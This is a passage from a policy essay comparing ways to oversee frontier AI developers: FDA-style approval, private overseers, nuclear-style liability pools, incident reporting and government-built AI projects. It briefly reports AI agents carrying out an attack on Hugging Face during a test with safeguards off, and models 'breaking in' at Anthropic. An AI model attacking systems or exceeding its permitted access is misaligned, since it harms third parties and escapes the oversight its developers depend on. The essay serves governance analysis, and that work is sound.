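The third condition is the hardest to meet. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank can't stop paying its supervisor after a disagreement, and that the supervisor can escalate gradually from questions to orders. But the Swiss supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years and never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Supervision depends on officials who are secure enough to use their powers. An American AI supervisor might hesitate to do so if the president could dismiss them, as he dismissed a nuclear commissioner in 2025.

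### Approval before release

Some people want an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define this approach as one in which companies must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether they may go further.

Each half strengthens the other. A company that can't sell without approval will test more than it otherwise would, and in the way the regulator wants. It also has a reason to be honest about its current product, because it will soon need approval for the next one. This incentive could be especially strong for AI developers, which release new models every few months.

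Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that drug approval depends on, then ask whether AI meets them, and largely conclude that it does not. The regulator must be able to identify the product and the company, observe the testing, detect unapproved development and measure the risk. Drug regulators know, for example, to look for liver damage, and they have statistics on how often it occurs. An AI product is hard even to identify, because several companies may contribute to one system, and nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms.

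The rules for testing drugs may carry over to AI better than the rules for selling them. A company needs the FDA's permission to test a new drug on people, long before it asks to sell it. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test, so a rule about releases would not have prevented it. A similar rule for AI testing would require developers to get a permit before running powerful agents with their safeguards off. Officials could check whether the test environment was sealed off from the internet, whether monitoring was running and who had the authority to stop the test, without having to predict everything the model might do.

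### Private oversight by choice

Fathom, an American campaign group, proposes private oversight bodies. It argues that nobody knows how frontier systems will develop or how people will use them, and that private bodies could revise their standards faster than a legislature and pay specialists more than a government can. California's SB 813 has created a voluntary version.

According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the United Nations panel on AI includes a similar but stronger idea among its options, in which companies would buy oversight from private supervisors that governments license and supervise.

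Both versions need a government that will remove lenient overseers. If developers choose their overseers, those overseers compete for the developers' fees and can become lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that Congress created to oversee accounting firms after Enron collapsed. This would help with overseers that developers have hired, but not with a developer that hires none.

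### Liability on the nuclear model

Ordinary liability gives AI developers too little reason to take care, according to an essay published by LawAI, a legal research institute. Developers are competing for an enormous market that a few companies may dominate, so they are under pressure to put new capabilities ahead of safety. Insurers might help, because an insurer that covered several developers would have a reason to pay for safety research that they could all use. In the same way, an insurer that covers most of a neighbourhood benefits more than any single owner from a precaution that protects every house.

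American nuclear law requires every reactor owner to pay into a shared pool after a serious accident. Reddy, a blogger, argues that this shared cost gave operators a reason to watch one another. A similar pool for AI would give rival developers the same reason to watch each other, and they are better placed than almost anyone to recognise a dangerous practice.

The history only partly fits this argument. Congress added the shared payments in 1975, but the power companies didn't found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations until 1979, after Three Mile Island. Fear of another accident was probably a stronger motive than the shared payments.

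An AI pool could work better because it would have far fewer members. If five developers agreed to match the nuclear industry's $16 billion, each would owe up to $3.2 billion. A developer would then bear a fifth of the cost of a rival's accident, compared with about a hundredth for the owner of one reactor, so it would have much more reason to watch its rivals' safety. The largest developers could probably afford this. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in eleven months. But such large commitments could leave less money for victims if a developer failed.

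Liability depends on victims being able to trace the harm and on money being able to repair it. Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until a week after the attack ended. Insurers would also need to estimate how likely harm is, and they offered the first commercial reactors very little cover. A promise of compensation would be worth very little if a catastrophe left few people to compensate.

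### Where the analogies hold and where they break

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI is software with many uses, that private companies lead its development, that it changes quickly, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that a poor match can also be instructive, because it shows which policies to avoid.

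That is reasonable, but if matches and mismatches both count in favour of the analogy, nothing could show that it is useless. She also excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so her selection probably under-represents people who found nothing to borrow. It is more useful to ask which conditions each control depends on and whether they hold for frontier AI.

Audits need a measurable standard, but *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) warns that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about how to judge a clinical trial or an aircraft's airworthiness. Setting an acceptable level of risk is harder still, although the Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* looks for guidance in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries. Security is a more promising place to start, because an auditor can establish whether a test environment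 has internet access without settling how dangerous the model is. RAND compared seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical companies, to find approaches that could apply to AI developers.

Regulators also learn from accidents, provided they hear about them. Nobody can hide an airliner crash, but Anthropic found the break-ins by its models only by searching old records. Aviation also has an anonymous, no-fault system for reporting minor incidents, which Barkett and colleagues recommend copying. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, accepts that the AI industry is still at an early stage of building such channels. A rule requiring developers to report incidents would also have to require them to keep records and search them.

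The small number of frontier developers makes oversight easier, since one overseer could visit them all. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval before release may be practical only in an industry with fairly few firms.

However, AI models are easy to copy. A carmaker can recall a faulty car, but a developer can't recall a model's weights once they are stolen or published. An openly published model may also have no company behind it for a supervisor to visit. Several of the writers Hatz reviewed would therefore control advanced chips, much as governments control uranium. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and controlling them helps less once a finished model is circulating. Preventing leaks thus matters more for AI than for most older technologies, and punishing developers afterwards achieves less.

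AI developers seem to share a reputation, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation covers the whole industry, although OpenAI's attack attracted the most attention. But AI developers compete directly, as oil companies do. Competitors can still cooperate, as airlines do when they share safety reports. However, airlines fly the same few types of aircraft, so a fault report helps all of them and gives away little. An AI developer's report might reveal how the developer trains its models, so a voluntary body for AI would probably need an outsider to collect the reports, remove trade secrets and pass the reports on.

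Fast development is a serious problem for any check that takes months. The 737 MAX took about five years to certify, and the regulator still did not keep up with Boeing's changes. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the system they describe has changed too much. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A growing gap between the two times would be a warning that developers were building on work that nobody had finished checking. Neither time would show that the model was safe, and a company could understate the build time by starting to count late.

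The lack of outside expertise is an old problem that is more severe in AI. Boeing's engineers knew more about the MAX than the regulator did, and DuPont knew more about PFOA. Barkett and colleagues argue that the gap in AI widens every year because people acquire the relevant knowledge by building the systems. The nuclear operators' institute addressed its own need for expertise by borrowing experienced staff from other companies. An AI regulator could do the same, with a waiting period before anyone moved between the regulator and a company they had inspected.

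International rivalry makes frontier AI resemble the weapons programmes more than civil aviation. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. Many writers now want an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that agency had no right to investigate Chernobyl. Hatz describes a model in which safety work increases danger by encouraging rivals to deploy immature systems sooner.

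Rivalry between AI developers is a fairly good reason not to expect one company to pause alone, but it does little to justify refusing inspections, incident reports or sealed test environments, most of which take little time. The Hanford nuclear site, for example, cut its emissions sharply while still producing plutonium for the arms race.

### If a government builds frontier AI

Most of these proposals assume that a private company develops the model and a government oversees it. A government could also build frontier AI itself or pay companies to do so. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Others favour a shared laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics.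 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between companies and allied governments, led by the United States. It predicts that training a single model will soon cost tens of billions of dollars, which would make public money more attractive.

A state project could have advantages. It would not need to please customers or investors, and if it replaced competing private projects, it would end the race between companies in that country. It could also protect its models with military security.

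These proposals often specify who would build the system more clearly than who would oversee it. The commission's specific recommendations covered long-term contracts and priority for supplies, and did not name a safety overseer.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that every military or intelligence programme using frontier AI keep a register of its important decisions. The government could classify an entry's contents but not its existence. Legislators would make funding depend on answers to the three questions about who can say no. Brundage and colleagues would write audit requirements into government contracts, with especially strong ones for defence.

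The American weapons programme suggests that this would not be enough. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had strong powers, but most of its members wanted more bombs. A committee overseeing an AI project would need members who doubted the project, as well as its own technical staff.

The Atomic Energy Commission judged the safety of systems it built itself. Those roles should be separate for AI, so a new regulator would need explicit authority over the government's own laboratories. It would also need protection against neglect, because empty seats weakened the safety board for the weapons plants without slowing the plants. Congress could discourage leaving seats empty by requiring the regulator's approval before each major training run or test, so that vacancies would stop the work. A president could still appoint loyalists, so fixed terms and protection from dismissal would matter too.

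Contractors would probably ask for an indemnity, as nuclear contractors did, and some may refuse the work without one. Congress could have the indemnity cover compensation to victims but not fines for breaking safety rules, the same division that applied at Rocky Flats.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy was much more effective against the people who might have held the programme to account than against the rival it was meant to exclude. Soviet spies obtained some of its most important secrets during the war, while families of the patients injected with plutonium waited about half a century for an explanation. This history gives little support to an argument that supporters of a secret AI project could make, that outside overseers would leak its methods to rivals. Such a project would have good reasons to hide its model weights and training methods, but few of those reasons would apply to its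 accident reports once officials had removed the technical details.
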